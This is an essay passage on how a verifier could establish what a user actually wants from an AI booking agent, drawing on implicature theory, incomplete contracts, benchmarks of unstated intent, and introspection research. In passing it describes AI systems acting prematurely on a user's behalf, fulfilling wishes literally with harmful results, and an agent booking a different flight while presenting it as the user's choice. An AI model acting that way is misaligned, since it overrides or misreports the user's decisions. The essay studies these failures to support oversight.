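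This difference affects whether a verifier has anything to compare an unformed detail with. If the traveller discovers her wishes, her attitude to the layover is a fact hidden even from her. The verifier could learn it by showing her the three flights, and how they were presented should not matter much. If she constructs her wishes, she might choose the €60 ticket if she first sees the saving, and the noon flight if she first sees the night on an airport bench. Two verifiers could then arrive at different comparators without either making a mistake.

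Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations in their study with real people, which supports their assumption that users rarely go back on an intent once they have formed it. But this does not settle which description is better, because someone who adopts the assistant's suggestion because she had no view of her own would not count as reversing a preference.

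### Acting before the wish is formed

Jo, De Simone and colleagues argue in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) that an AI can do harm by carrying out a request too early. The name comes from the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep while it floods the room. People often start a task with abstract goals and make them concrete by working on it. An assistant that treats the first request as a complete specification makes intermediate decisions that the user would otherwise have thought through.

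Jo and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. In *premature execution*, the system acts before the user has worked out what she wants. In *false satisfaction*, she is pleased at first, but the result does not serve her longer-term goals. In *anchoring*, the system's first suggestion shapes her later thinking, and she explores fewer alternatives.

They also propose ways to measure these failures. For premature execution, they multiply how strongly the system commits to a course of action at each turn by how unclear the user still is and how much she has to revise afterwards, then add up the results for all turns. This would miss a traveller who has no view on layovers and accepts the €60 ticket, because she revises nothing. A separate measure of false satisfaction might detect her case. It is the drop from her satisfaction at the end of the interaction to her satisfaction some time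 later. If she gives the booking 9 out of 10 on Thursday and 3 after her night in the airport, the drop is 6. But that could mean either that the agent took over a decision she should have made, or that she made the decision herself and underestimated how unpleasant the wait would be.

The paper tested existing assistants qualitatively, trying two training methods on scenarios in writing, education and advice. One method often produced polished work before the user had considered the key decisions, and the other tended to ask generic questions that were sometimes unnecessary. These examples show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

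Kim and colleagues would agree with much of this argument. They too reject the assumption that users arrive with complete intents, and they cite research showing that people struggle to move away from a result that looks finished. But they reward an assistant for quickly making the user's wishes specific, while Jo and colleagues also care whether the user or the assistant does the thinking. A full draft may help a user find out what she wants efficiently, but it may also anchor her to the assistant's version.

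One objection is that many people use an assistant to avoid this effort. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that users tend to prefer quick, low-effort interactions and that making them reflect can be paternalistic. They suggest that a system should minimise the expected cost of a wrong response plus λ times the cost of gathering more context, where the system's designer chooses the weight λ. They concede that nobody knows the right value and that it may differ between users.

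The objection is stronger for a flight than for a personal essay. Working out what one thinks is part of the point of writing an essay, but few people would feel deprived if they never formed a view on layovers. The traveller can also say "just pick something sensible", which makes the layover an open detail, at least within reasonable limits. The verifier then only has to check that the choice was sensible. But Jo and colleagues point out that premature execution is more serious when an AI makes purchases, because the harm may be irreversible. Unlike a writer, who can discard a draft, a traveller may not be able to get her money back.

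If the agent does discuss the options with her first, the verifier will want to know what she had decided before the agent made any suggestions. Ram and colleagues found that systems seldom track which parts of a jointly formed intent came from the user and which from the system. One exception is the design tool CoExploreDS, which marks who contributed each part. A booking agent could keep a similar record, noting that she specified Lisbon and Friday herself and chose noon only after seeing the agent's list.

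## What instructions leave unsaid

A record of who contributed each part of a booking would cover only what the traveller and the agent stated. People also convey things without saying them, and they rely on conditions they have never thought about. A verifier who left these out would compare the agent's aim with only part of what the traveller wanted.

### Implicature

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the standard account of how people mean more than they say. He starts from the fact that people in a conversation usually share some purpose. They therefore expect each other to follow what he calls the *cooperative principle*, which is to contribute whatever that purpose requires at that point. He divides the principle into maxims of four kinds:

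- *Quantity*: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- *Quality*: do not say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding ambiguity.

Grice wrote these maxims for exchanges of information and said they would need to be broadened to cover other uses of talk, such as directing what people do. He also found similar expectations in practical work. If someone mending a car needs four screws, they expect a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

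An **implicature** is something a speaker means and expects the hearer to infer, but does not say. In one of Grice's examples, a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. Her remark would be irrelevant if she thought the garage was closed or had no petrol, so she implicates that it is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol.

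Suppose the traveller says, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. I've got a wedding dinner there that evening." The agent can work out what she means in steps like Grice's:

1. She has mentioned a dinner, which is not a feature of any flight.
2. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating, so the dinner is probably relevant to the booking.
3. It is relevant if she thinks the flight has to land in time for it.
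4. She knows the agent can see this, and she has done nothing to stop it from drawing that conclusion.
5. So she means that the flight has to land in time for dinner.

This rules out the €60 itinerary, which lands on Saturday. According to Grice, the hearer relies on the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, and both people must know or assume that they both have access to all of this. If the dinner appears only in her calendar, and she does not know that the agent can read it, she has implicated nothing about when she needs to land, so that detail is unexpressed.

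A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself, as the traveller would by adding "but I don't mind missing it". Context can also cancel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which usually implicates that not all do. The speaker can cancel this by adding "Indeed, all do", and the implicature doesn't arise if she obviously doesn't know about the rest. A verifier therefore needs the whole conversation, because a later remark may change what an earlier one conveyed.

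Some implicatures require little knowledge of the speaker. "Some" suggests "not all" in so many contexts that a verifier who knows English will usually interpret it correctly. The remark about the dinner is harder to interpret, and its implicature is vague. Grice says that several suppositions may each make sense of a remark, and then the implicature is an open-ended choice among them. The traveller may need to land by six, or by three so that she has time to change.

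Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, treat this as a matter of degree. In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee and she replies that she doesn't want energising drinks at this time of day. Peter can be confident that she is refusing coffee. He has some reason to think she would also refuse cola, and less reason to think she would refuse tea. If he brought her tea, it would be hard to say whether he had gone against her wishes.

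Listeners can also infer things that the speaker did not mean. If the agent books a late flight home because people tend to sleep in after weddings, its guess may be sensible, but the traveller did not imply that she wanted a late flight. A verifier should not count the guess as part of her instruction just because the agent can explain its reasoning.

### Conditions nobody thinks of

The philosopher John Searle imagines ordering in a restaurant by saying "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." He assumes that the staff will not deliver the meal to his house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. These assumptions are **background conditions**, which everyone in a conversation takes for granted, though the speaker may never have thought of them.

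Background conditions differ from implicatures in what they require of the speaker. On Grice's definition, a person who implicates something thinks that the hearer can work out that she believes it. The diner has no such thought about concrete. The traveller's remark about the dinner implicates something about her arrival time. But if she never considers that the agent might issue the ticket in someone else's name, she is relying on a background condition.

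Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, finds three features of background conditions in Searle's examples:

- There is no definite number of them.
- If they change, so does what counts as carrying out the instruction. Slicing a lawn into strips is normally a bad way to obey an order to cut the grass, but it could be the right way for a firm that sells lawns to people in a hurry.
- A speaker cannot state them all, because anything she adds relies on further background conditions. If the diner asks the waiter to put the steak on the table in front of him, he still hasn't mentioned a plate.

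*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a request carried out by something that does not share human values. An imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, produces a chosen outcome by resetting time until it occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. If he had specified that she must be alive, she might have survived with terrible injuries, and any further condition would leave other gaps. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe with such a device unless it includes the whole of human morality. A firefighter would only need to hear "get my mother out", because firefighters already share most of the values that the wish leaves unstated.

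The Outcome Pump needs so many conditions partly because it can do almost anything. A booking agent that can only choose between three tickets has few ways to go wrong, though it would have more if it could also move the traveller's meetings or borrow money in her name. Unlike the Outcome Pump, a language model has learned a great deal about what people take for granted, but it may know a condition without aiming to respect it.

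### Whether people intend what they never considered

Recanati thinks background conditions are part of what a speaker means. A diner who orders a steak clearly means that the waiter should put it in front of him, although he neither says this nor hints at it. If the steak arrived encased in concrete, he would complain that it was not what he had ordered.

This answer does not require the diner to have thought about concrete. In relevance theory, the approach Unger and Buschmeier use, a proposition is *manifest* to a person to the extent that they are likely to entertain it and accept it as true. A proposition can be manifest to someone who never thinks of it, so the diner and the waiter can share a condition because both would accept it as soon as it came up.

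The opposite answer is that nobody can intend something they have never considered. The diner has not settled any question about concrete, so on Bratman's account he has no intention about it. Otherwise, ordering a steak would involve an unlimited number of intentions. Someone who takes this view can say that the diner complained because he was disposed to reject such a steak, even though he had no intention about it. Similarly, the traveller might complain about a dull in-flight film, but it would be odd to say that she had intended to see a good one.

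If background conditions are part of the traveller's intention, a verifier can treat them as part of what she currently wishes. If they are not, the verifier has to check the agent against both her intention and what she would want if the matter came up. Either way, the verifier would fail an agent that issued the ticket in someone else's name.

The two answers differ for conditions that a person would have to think about. A traveller who would reject a 22-hour layover without weighing it against the fare can fairly be said to have taken its absence for granted. If she would have to deliberate, the layover is better treated as a detail of her intention that she had not yet formed. Many cases fall in between, so a verifier should not expect a sharp boundary.

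### What silence shows

If the traveller says nothing about layovers, the agent has to decide what her silence means. The maxim of Quantity suggests that this depends on the requirement, because a cooperative speaker should mention an unusual one, but mentioning an obvious one would give more information than the hearer needs. According to the encyclopedia, people can express things by not saying something, but this does not fit Grice's definition of implicature as meaning one thing by saying another.

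Suppose 90% of travellers would reject a 22-hour layover, but only 10% of those mention it when they ask for a flight, because they think it goes without saying. Suppose also that 5% need a special meal, and that 90% of those mention it. Nobody mentions a condition they don't have. If *p* is the probability that a traveller has a condition, and *m* is the probability that she mentions it if she has it, Bayes' theorem gives:

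Probability that she has the condition, given that she does not mention it = *p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*))

For the layover, this is (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.81/0.91, or about 0.89. For the meal, it is (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.005/0.955, or about 0.005. Her silence hardly changes the estimate for the layover, but it cuts the estimate for a special meal to about a tenth. An agent that treated silence as permission to book the layover would be wrong for roughly eight out of nine travellers who said nothing.

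These figures are for travellers in general, and a particular person may have different habits. Some people list everything they want, while others don't mention a special meal because they assume the airline has it on file.

| Traveller | Condition | *p* | *m* | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No 22-hour layover | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| Lists everything she wants | No 22-hour layover | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
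| Typical | Special meal | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Assumes the airline has her meal on file | Special meal | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

A request that doesn't mention layovers can leave the agent nearly sure that a long one is unacceptable, or close to undecided, depending on the speaker. To interpret an instruction, the agent therefore needs a model of what the speaker thinks is obvious. The verifier also needs such a model to judge whether the agent's interpretation was reasonable.

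The people an agent knows least about may also leave out the most important facts. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) uses the maxim of Quantity to explain why people living under severe constraints seldom describe them. A refugee without papers may ask how to feed her family without mentioning her legal status, which is an ordinary part of her life. If the agent uses a value of *p* that is right for its users in general, it will almost certainly assume that she can go to the authorities. Her request may still contain clues. *HearsayBench* points out that an elaborate workaround for a simple problem can suggest that the obvious solution is not available.

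What the agent should do depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the probabilities. Even a 0.5% chance of a special meal could matter if the reason for it is a severe allergy. The agent may also be able to ask instead of inferring.

### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares the objective that designers give an AI system with a contract between a principal and an agent. Contracts rarely specify what to do in every situation, because the parties cannot foresee them all, writing down the ones they can foresee is costly, and a court may be unable to verify some of the relevant facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems' objectives are incomplete for similar reasons.

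Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that receives a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its way, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on the boxes. An employee would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. The law and social norms fill in her contract's missing terms, and she can predict how people would react if she broke the vase. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the norms and institutions that fill the gaps in human contracts.

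Courts often fill gaps in a contract by asking what reasonable parties would have agreed, which doesn't require knowing what the actual parties were thinking. A verifier could likewise ask what people normally expect when someone books them a flight. This would probably rule out the 22-hour layover for most customers, but it can give the wrong answer for an unusual one. If the traveller is a student who is happy to sleep in airports, an agent that follows custom and books the €95 flight has spent €35 of her money on comfort she did not want.

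Parties to a contract can often override the terms the law would otherwise supply, much as a speaker can cancel an implicature. The student could say, "I don't mind long layovers." But she would have to realise that the agent might assume she does mind them, and people may not think of that.

### Tests with a "correct" unstated wish

Researchers who test whether AI systems respect unstated conditions first have to decide what those conditions are. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which an agent operates a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Besides connecting them, the agent has to switch the sound to mono so that both people hear everything, centre the left-right balance and make sure the podcast is still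 playing.

An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, though it met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario. The tested models all predate a year of rapid progress, so the result is weak evidence about the best agents now. The scenarios were also selected for difficulty. A language model repeatedly revised the drafts to make other models fail, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The pass rate therefore doesn't estimate how often agents fail at ordinary requests.

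The researchers and their reviewers decided which unstated wishes counted as correct. An author refined each draft, and two independent experts checked, among other things, that its requirements reflected shared expectations rather than the author's quirks. All of them had to agree. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the requirements may not represent users of different ages, cultures and technical backgrounds.

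A reasonable requirement can leave something out. In the AirPods scenario, the phone's audio balance was set well to the right, and centring it makes sense for two people sharing earbuds. But if the owner had chosen that setting because of weak hearing in one ear, they would probably want it restored after the podcast, and the scenario has no criterion for that. The agents could not ask why the balance was off-centre because the test did not allow questions.

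HearsayBench tests advice instead of actions. Its 400 scenarios are requests for help from people whose options are limited by something they do not state. In one, a travel ban prevents a PhD student in the United States from attending her father's burial, and a model that suggests an emergency visa has missed her situation. Iranmanesh and colleagues took the hidden circumstances from reports by the United Nations and other human rights bodies, then asked 57 people familiar with the regions to check a random sample. The checkers at first saw only the request and had to work out who might be writing. They recognised the situation in 189 of 200 cases.

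This is good evidence that a well-informed reader can recover the unstated facts, and it is more direct than the experts' approval in Implicit Intelligence. However, the researchers recruited the checkers through university communities for international students. The checkers knew the countries, but few of them can have been in the position of, say, a child in bonded labour. The benchmark also requires less knowledge of individual wishes than a booking does, since almost anyone who asks for help wants advice they can follow.

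Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. All 15 models scored higher for recognising the person's situation than for recommending something the person could do, by an average of 0.81 points. The two scores measure different things, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret. The gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 for recognition and 4.17 for feasibility. But it averaged only 3.08 for the safety of its advice, and no other model scored higher. Even if a verifier established that an agent understood the principal's circumstances, they would still have to check whether it acted on that understanding.

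In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) tested implicature more directly by giving models a question, a context and five possible meanings. The correct meaning was the one that at least four out of five human annotators chose. On a subset of 400 hard cases, the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, was right 67% of the time, compared with 88% for the average annotator. The models often read too much into a question. For example, when an older sibling asked a younger one who was struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", the annotators took it as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

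Agreement among hearers shows what people would normally infer, which may differ from what a speaker meant. Arai and Ren had GPT-4o write each context to convey a particular meaning. In the hard subset, the annotators agreed on that meaning only 27% of the time, and in the other cases their reading became the correct answer. The researchers had selected these cases partly because of such disagreements. With a real speaker, the minority reading might be the right one.

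Researchers who set the goal themselves know what counts as correct. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), models act as directors who tell a builder how to assemble a Lego structure. A single builder that could see the whole target and had a list of legal moves completed 92% to 93% of the structure. When three directors gave the instructions, completion was 40% to 46%, even though every model could see the target from all sides. The list of moves may explain some of the difference, and because models both gave and followed the instructions, it is unclear which role the errors came from. But the result suggests that agents can lose a lot of information in conversation even when the goal is definite.

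In Implicit Intelligence, HearsayBench and DRInQ, the AI had to infer the wish or situation of an invented person. These tests can show whether an AI understands what experts, local people or most hearers would expect, but not how often those expectations match what an actual principal wants.

### Developers' rules for reading requests

AI developers also tell their models how far to go beyond the literal request. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. The constitution also says Claude should respect standards that are close to background conditions, which users might not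 mention even if asked about their goals, such as staying in the programming language they already use.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, likewise told models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, and to consider people's plausible implicit goals. But they told models not to act on goals that the instructions neither stated nor logically required. For example, if a user was having trouble with a colleague, the model could suggest how to approach the colleague, but could not contact them on its own initiative.

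Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its example of a programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug. Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, the traveller's agent could mention that the noon flight avoids an early start, but would have little freedom to spend an extra €45 on a guess. If it had inferred from the wedding dinner that she would need a hotel, it could say so, but should not book one.

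Such rules give a verifier a public standard for how an agent should interpret requests. They do not specify which interpretations a particular user would consider too literal or too liberal, so the verifier still has to estimate that from what is known about the user.

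## How well people know their own intentions and reasons

The obvious way to learn what a user wants is to ask. If a verifier asks the traveller about the noon flight to Lisbon, she might state an intention ("I mean to be there for the dinner"), explain her choice ("I picked noon because I can't stand early mornings") or predict how she will feel ("I'll be glad of the sleep"). She could be right about her intention and wrong about her reasons or her future feelings.

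Her reasons matter because they help the verifier predict what she would want in cases nobody has asked her about. If she chose the noon flight to avoid an early start, she would probably also pay to avoid a 6 a.m. flight home. But if she chose it because it was at the bottom of the list, the verifier can infer little about what she would want for the return trip.

### Knowing what one intends

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A woman writing a letter can say so without looking at her hand. Anscombe also distinguished statements of intention from predictions by how the speaker would justify them. If the traveller says "I'm going to Lisbon on Friday", she would justify it with a reason for going, such as the wedding. A colleague who predicts that she will go would cite evidence,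 such as the ticket on her desk.

In one of Anscombe's examples, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Thompson (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, explains that if the basket does not match, the detective should correct the list, but the shopper should correct the basket. The traveller's intention is like the shopper's list, so if the agent books a flight for Saturday, this does not show that she was wrong about intending to fly on Friday. The verifier's record of her wishes is more like the detective's list, and the verifier should correct it if she intends something else.

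This kind of knowledge has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. She knows what she intends but is mistaken about where she is heading. Anscombe considers a man who directs a project without seeing it, and asks how he can know what is being done if nobody carries out his orders. Once the traveller has delegated the booking, she is in the same position as this man. She can say what she told the agent to achieve, but she has to look at the ticket to find out what it did.

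Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, reports that critics have called Anscombe's view confused and false, but defends it. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter about Anscombe's book, argues that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it.

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, disagrees more fundamentally. He denies that people have direct access to their own attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, and argues that they interpret themselves with the same ability they use to work out what other people are thinking. The traveller would then know her intention much as a friend would, but with more evidence, including her own inner speech and mental images. Carruthers supports this partly by arguing that neither child development nor clinical cases show people able to understand their own minds but not other people's, or the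 reverse, as one might expect if they had a separate faculty for knowing their own minds. Robbins (2009), in *Guilt by dissociation*, replies that this conclusion is premature at best.

If Carruthers is right, a verifier who had read enough of the traveller's messages could in principle know her intention as well as she does. On Anscombe's view, the traveller doesn't rely on evidence, so the verifier cannot come to know her intention better than she does just by collecting more of it. Both views allow that she will normally be right about something as plain as meaning to fly on Friday, but they also leave room to doubt her. Anscombe describes a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says he was only doing his job. She asks whether he can settle what he intended just by saying so.

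### Knowing why one chose

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their choices. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nisbett and Wilson had not planned to study position, but were trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people with the smell of the garments.

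When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson are not sure why the effect occurs, but they suggest that shoppers may habitually look at everything before choosing, which would favour the items they see last.

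Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. They therefore argue that a correct explanation shows that someone is aware of her own reasoning only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers given a general description of the situation. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, people read a file about a woman, judged her in four ways and said how various facts had influenced them. For three of the judgements, including how much they liked her, their reports had correlations of only −0.31 to 0.14 with the facts' real effects. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.) For judgements of her intelligence, the correlation was 0.94, but observers who had heard only a summary of the facts reached 0.98.

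The stocking study shows less than it may seem to. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, but that introspection should be judged on whether they know the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and found the last one smoother, without knowing why it seemed smoother. Nisbett and Wilson also say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They accept that people know their own plans better than observers do, so their argument does little to weaken the traveller's authority about her intention.

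A verifier could still generalise wrongly from her choice. If the noon flight was last on the agent's list, she may have chosen it partly for that reason, yet sincerely say she chose it because she needs her sleep. The verifier might then conclude that she would pay €45 to avoid any early flight.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) seems to cast doubt on whether people even know what they chose. In the experiment, 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and were asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. In three of these rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected instead.

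Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when later reports of noticing something are included. Johansson and colleagues named this failure *choice blindness*. Most participants then explained the choice they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they explained their real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn.

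*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals it influenced. This method has the advantage of identifying particular explanations that must be wrong, such as when someone who chose a blonde explains why she chose dark hair.

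However, a participant who says nothing may still have noticed the swap. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out people simply being afraid to speak up. Later experiments make this less certain. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer version in which 32 people in Singapore reported 16.9% of swaps at the time. Twelve people reported at least one swap during the task, and another twelve mentioned the problem when a questionnaire asked about it, for a total of 75% of participants. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later reports may have been guesses.

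Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for signs of detection that did not depend on people reporting a swap. They tested 64 people in two experiments, each with eight swaps in 30 rounds, and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Among the 56 participants with usable pupil data, pupils widened more on average when the computer showed the rejected picture than when it showed the chosen one, whether or not the participant reported the swap.

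The first experiment, which used colour photographs, provides the stronger evidence. Its 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the manipulation and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. The participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked pairs that had not been swapped. Nine of the ten people who had reported no swaps explained that they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others had first suspected that they had pressed the wrong key.

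The second experiment used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original photographs, and its results are more mixed. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils widened even for swaps they never identified. The first experiment found no significant widening for such swaps, but it had only 16 of these trials. Wider pupils show that a person registered something about the picture, but not that they consciously noticed the swap. Grassi and colleagues also used a computer, so their participants could blame a technical error, whereas people facing a card trick would have had to doubt their own eyes or accuse the experimenter. Their results make it likely that earlier studies overstated choice blindness, but don't show that it never happens.

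People may also keep their original opinion when they fail to notice a change. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 2014) asked 88 people to rate how likeable 20 faces were, then altered three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. When the researchers later revealed that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, participants gave the altered rating about 3% of the time and came within one point of their original rating in 84.5% of cases. They may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings, but either would let a verifier recover the original opinion.

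Suppose the agent books the €95 flight after the traveller has chosen noon, and presents it as her choice. The verifier should not take her silence as confirmation. She may not have noticed, or she may assume that she clicked on the wrong flight or that noon had sold out. The verifier would learn more by telling her that the agent might have made a mistake and asking which flight she chose. Both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments suggest that she would be more likely to object if she had been confident about her choice, because people reported more swaps when they had been surer of their original decision.

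### Checking people's explanations against their choices

The studies so far mostly show people making mistakes, so they provide little evidence of how accurate people's explanations usually are. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured this accuracy with 723 people who made choices and 421 observers, all in the United States. Each of the 723 made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table that listed nine attributes of each. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

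The researchers assumed that a person gives each attribute a *weight* for how much it matters to her. In the standard model of such choices, she multiplies an option's score on each attribute by the weight, adds up the results and takes the option with the higher total. Suppose the traveller gives a low price a weight of 0.4 and a convenient departure a weight of 0.8. The 6 a.m. flight scores 1 for price and 0.2 for departure, so its total is 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56. The noon flight scores 0.5 for price and 1 for departure, so its total is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, and she takes it.

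Most participants used something simpler. The researchers considered three shortcuts, which people can combine:

- deciding on a single attribute and ignoring the rest
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all
- noting only which option is better on each attribute, and not by how much

After the 100 choices, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers meanwhile worked out which weights and method best fitted each person's choices. For each person they then calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that fitted her choices. (Researchers have since tested AI models' reports about themselves in a similar way.)

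| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Named their whole method correctly (17% by guessing) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

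The second row matters because about half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they could get a nearly perfect correlation just by naming it. The averages fall only slightly when these people are excluded. People reported their weights least accurately for the films, the only choices with a real consequence, though the films also differed from the homes in other ways.

The observers provide the kind of comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to infer the weights and method. Observers were paid more for more accurate answers and choosers were not, but the choosers still did better. Their reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and about five times as much for films. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the whole method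 correctly.

This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that an onlooker can't work out from the choices themselves. That knowledge may not come from direct introspection. Someone might remember earlier house-hunting, or know that she has always hated small rooms, and Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that such private knowledge could make a person more accurate than an observer. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though they accept that their data don't rule it out. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other respects. The source of the traveller's extra knowledge matters little to a verifier, because her answer is useful either way.

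The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists and others in the field to forecast the results for homes. Their average forecast for the correlation was 0.44, about half the true figure. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. But on average they expected 36% of people to name their whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

People varied widely around these averages. Some described their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance. Part of this spread is probably noise, since each correlation is based on only nine attributes. The researchers tested whether attention, reasoning ability or people's belief in their own self-insight predicted accuracy, and none of them reliably did. A verifier therefore cannot identify the travellers whose explanations are trustworthy by asking how well they know themselves. It would be better to give the traveller some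 pairs of flights and see whether her choices fit the weights she reports.

### New and delegated tasks

Morris and colleagues note that most real choices do not come as a table of attributes. Flights are a partial exception, since search results usually list the price, times and stops side by side. If the traveller has just compared dozens of flights this way, her account of what mattered to her is probably better evidence than the verifier's inference from her choices. The homes and films also met the conditions under which Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports, because the influences on people's choices were in plain view and were sensible reasons for choosing. Morris and colleagues' study provides less evidence about influences like the position of the stockings. It randomised the order of the two options and did not test whether people knew about any effect of order. The traveller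 might accurately report how much price and departure time mattered, yet be unaware that she favours whatever comes last.

Her reports may also be less accurate when her choices are less structured than those in the study. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they described their choices immediately afterwards. They faced the same nine attributes 100 times, which may have encouraged simple rules that are easy to put into words. Morris and colleagues concede that people might use different weights when choosing a real home.

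If the traveller delegates the booking, she may never compare the flights, and then she has no choice of her own to describe. When she tells the verifier "price matters most to me", she may be recalling other trips or guessing how she would decide on this one. Morris and colleagues tested only reports about choices people had just made, and they say their results do not cover choices people expect to make. Her guess is even less reliable for something unfamiliar, like the 22-hour layover, because she may be forming a preference as she answers.

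Predictions can go wrong in the same way as explanations. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Participants insisted that the others had not influenced them. A separate group, who only heard the experiments described, predicted that the presence of others would not affect their own behaviour either. Nisbett and Wilson note that people may not want to admit to such an influence when someone needs help, and the traveller has no comparable reason to deceive herself about a layover. But she may still leave out whatever she has never experienced, such as how cold the terminal gets at night. The verifier might do better to ask people who have sat through such a wait how unpleasant it is.

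## Current wishes and informed wishes as the standard

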